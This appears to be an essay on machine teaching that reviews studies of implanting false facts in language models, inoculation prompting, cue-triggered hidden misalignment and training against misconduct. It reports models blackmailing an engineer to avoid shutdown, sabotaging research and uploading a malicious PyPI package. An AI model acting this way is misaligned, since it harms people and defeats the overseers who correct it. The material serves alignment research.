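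The advice is good, but it doesn't depend on the claim about reality. A teacher who thinks physics describes the world as it is can still ask why a student made a mistake. Von Glasersfeld writes that good teachers have always worked this way without the theory, so their success is no evidence for the theory.

His claim about constraints is also weaker than it sounds. Ruling out 999 of the 1,000 codes on a three-digit lock gives away the code. Whether a lesson merely guides a learner or practically determines the result depends on how much it leaves open, which can be calculated for simple artificial learners.

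### The best lesson for a known learner

Machine teaching is the study of which examples a teacher should choose to lead a learner to a known target. In 1995 Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied the teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples needed to single out a target from all the rules in a known class. Xiaojin Zhu described machine teaching in 2015 as the inverse of machine learning, because the teacher starts from the result and works back to the training data. The best examples therefore depend on the learner's algorithm.

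Suppose a learner has to sort numbers between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above some threshold are positive and the rest are negative, and the teacher wants the learner to adopt a threshold of 0.5. The teacher gives one negative example and one positive one. One learner puts its threshold halfway between them, and another puts it at the lowest positive example:

| Negative example | Positive example | Threshold of the midpoint learner | Threshold of the lowest-positive learner |
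|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.5 | 0.501 |

A teacher who knows that the learner takes the midpoint between its examples can teach a threshold of 0.5 with 0 and 1. A learner that takes the lowest positive example as its threshold would call almost everything negative after that lesson, but it can learn the target from the single example 0.5. A teacher who doesn't know the learner's rule can use 0.499 and 0.501, because any learner that fits both examples must place its threshold between them, within 0.001 of the target.

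As von Glasersfeld would expect, the examples only rule out thresholds, and each learner reaches its own threshold in its own way. But for any learner in the stated class, the teacher still fixes that threshold to within 0.001 without knowing the learner's internal structure.

The guarantee fails outside that class. A learner that memorized the examples would get 0.501 right and might get 0.7 wrong. Another might look for intervals instead of thresholds and conclude that only numbers from 0.501 to 0.6 are positive. Teachers of language models are in a much worse position, because nobody can list the rules a model might adopt. For instance, examples of insecure code fit both a narrow habit of writing bad code and the broad misconduct known as emergent misalignment.

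### Teaching a model a false fact

A teacher who can't calculate what a lesson will leave open can still measure what the learner got from it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, which they tried to implant one at a time in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They compared three methods:

- *Prompting.* Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the best one.
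- *Editing.* The researchers split the false story into single statements and wrote them into the weights with AlphaEdit, a more recent method of the same general kind as ROME.
- *Synthetic documents.* They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To measure how deeply a model believed such a fact, Slocum and colleagues first checked whether it used the fact without being asked about it, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the model in two ways. In one test they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and in another a second model argued against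 the fact for four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model's activations for the false fact resembled those for true statements.

Editing did badly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a fact but no coherent picture. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks, but many abandoned it under pressure. Models trained on documents also used it, but they mostly kept to it when challenged and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer deliberation made almost no difference.

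A standard truth probe classified most of the false facts as true in both the prompted models and the models trained on documents, so it would not have distinguished between them. An auditor who relied on the probe alone would have concluded that the prompted models believed the false facts, even though those models gave them up in an argument.

Synthetic documents worked less well for implanting claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text stating the law, it identified the law as false. The model therefore did not believe the law by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence. With more demanding probes, the researchers could also distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The exceptions were highly plausible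 falsehoods, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. The probes may have partly detected quirks of the synthetic documents, although the researchers also implanted true facts in the same way to guard against this.

Slocum and colleagues could predict fairly well from the starting model how successfully training would implant a fact. Before training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answers. These probabilities accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most of their measures. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility were much less predictive. A trainer choosing among several starting models could run the same test on each before training any of them. The starting model also mattered in subliminal learning, where the same number lists had very different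 effects on different models.

With the total held at 40,000 documents, greater variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in other contexts. A teacher who asked only direct questions would therefore miss the benefit. This result is close to von Glasersfeld's distinction between training and teaching. Replacing respected institutions in the documents with invented ones, or removing them, made no difference to what the model believed, contrary to some intuitions from human teaching.

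Prompts can work better if a developer first trains the model to trust them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents while the relevant facts were in a marked block of the prompt, so that the models would learn to accept any facts in that block. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the models still abandoned the beliefs when someone pushed back over several turns. Beliefs implanted by training on documents about the particular fact withstood this pushback.

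### An instruction that changes what examples teach

Trainers can also change what a model learns from training examples without changing the answers in them. In October 2025, two groups described inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to the training examples. The trainer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on solutions to school math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to write this way even when answering unrelated questions. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" added before every example. Every training answer was still in Spanish, but when prompted without that sentence, the new model answered in English, still often in capitals.

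A small model of the process shows why this might work. Let a network's leaning toward Spanish be

s = b + ci

where *b* is its general leaning, *i* is 1 if the instruction is present and 0 if it isn't, and *c* is the effect of the instruction. The network answers in Spanish with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the loss on a Spanish example is −ln p, one training step raises *b* by η(1 − p). Suppose *b* starts at −5 and *c* at 10:

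| Training example | Probability of Spanish before training | First change in *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.7% | 0.993η |
| With the instruction | 99.3% | 0.007η |

The same Spanish answer changes the general leaning about 150 times as much without the instruction as with it. When the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, the algorithm has almost no error left to correct. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that inoculation makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general.

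An instruction should then work only if the model already connects it with the behavior, meaning that *c* in the formula is large. To test this, the researchers first trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." That sentence, which had not worked before this training, then inoculated against Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did. "You are Alice," which they had linked to capital letters in the same way, was less effective.

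Maturana could cite this as a case where the network's structure determines how a sentence affects it. He would be right, but the researchers had created the relevant structure in an earlier round of training.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, offers a way to choose the instruction. The trainer tries several on the starting model and picks the one that most strongly brings out the unwanted behavior. In four of five cases, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation (0.57 to 0.90). The method failed for a Qwen model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, because none of the candidates had any effect on it. The method can also miss small differences in wording that matter. One instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing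 "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective.

### Habits that wait for a cue

In the formula, inoculation leaves *c* large, so the network still answers in Spanish whenever the instruction returns. Real models often do the same. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for his favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked the model to give its name in the format used for the biographical answers, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time.

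The researchers then trained ten models on the same examples with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100%, far higher than in models trained without inoculation. Some models even adopted the persona when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters." A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

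Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control, in which models are trained on insecure code presented as educational. This training had earlier seemed to cause no broader misconduct. GPT-4.1 models trained this way again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

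Mixing bad training examples with good ones can hide the misalignment that the bad ones cause. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when a system prompt told them to format their answers as Python strings. For models trained only on insecure code, further training on 10,000 well-behaved conversations did lower the rate with the Python format to about 0.4%, but that was still ten times the rate without that format.

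A trainer who tests a model only in situations unlike those in its training can wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Most of these models passed the standard questions, which had nothing to do with code. The tests also need to include otherwise unrelated questions that share some feature with the training examples, such as their format, their subject or a phrase from the instructions.

Trainers can make the cue harder to reproduce. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English label for the unwanted trait with a newly coined token. Typing the English label brought back misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after an earlier form of inoculation, and at most 8% of the time after training with the coined token. With the new method, though, one family of models also lost some of the behavior the trainers wanted to keep.

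### Examples with reasons

Anthropic met the problem of narrow lessons when it tried to stop its models from taking drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in tests that offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

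| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

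The examples in the second row all showed an assistant resisting temptation, but they helped surprisingly little. To get better examples, the researchers gave the model that wrote the answers an extra instruction, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. They deleted the instruction before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the opportunity to misbehave. The results were similar when every set had the same number of transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

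The advice examples resemble the tests much less, because in them a user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. Claude had revised each answer to agree better with Anthropic's written principles. Without this revision, the advice examples left the rate of misaligned behavior at 19%, barely below the starting point.

These experiments are good evidence that text with careful reasoning teaches more than text that shows only the right action. They are weaker evidence that the model acts *for* those reasons, because the reasoning was part of the visible answer and the revision may have improved other things too. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

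They also report that placing an instruction to be ruthless before examples of very good conduct during training lowered misalignment further. This is the reverse of inoculation. The instruction makes good conduct less likely, so the training algorithm has more to correct, and each good example should shift the model's general tendencies more.

The principles behind the revised answers come from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends Claude to have. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about this constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same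 information. But they still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think," so they had learned about a character without fully adopting it.

A model with good reasons for its behavior can still do harm if it misjudges its situation. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Mythos 5, a later model, still uploaded a malicious package to PyPI in a run where it reasoned as if real systems were simulated.

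### Adjusting the lesson to the learner

A teacher who doesn't know how a learner works can find out by asking it questions between lessons. In 2017 Weiyang Liu and colleagues studied this kind of teaching, in which the teacher chooses each new example to suit the learner's current state. This is a form of feedback, like the rule that brought different rooms to the same temperature.

Suppose the teacher has given both threshold learners the examples 0.4 and 0.6, and now asks them about 0.55. The midpoint learner, with its threshold at 0.5, correctly answers "positive." The lowest-positive learner answers "negative," so the teacher corrects it, and its threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.55. If the teacher next asks about 0.525 and keeps halving the distance to the target of 0.5, this learner comes within 0.001 of the target after seven corrections in total.

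The same correction would have harmed the midpoint learner. Adding 0.55 as a positive example would have moved its threshold from the correct value of 0.5 to 0.475. The teacher can tell whether the example will help only by looking at the learner's answer. This is the main valid point behind von Glasersfeld's interest in students' errors, and it applies to a machine whether or not the machine understands anything.

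Developers of language models work in much the same way when they train a model, test it, look for the cause of a failure and change the data. But a test becomes less informative once it guides the training. After training on dilemmas much like those in the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Google's accidental penalty similarly made written reasoning less useful for finding shortcuts, because the training had acted on that reasoning.

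Keeping test questions out of the training data is only a partial remedy. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on the same few tests, so the tests could influence the choice of data even when no example resembled them. On their broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on dilemmas close to the tests. The most convincing check would use situations that nobody had used to choose the examples, the instructions or the starting model.
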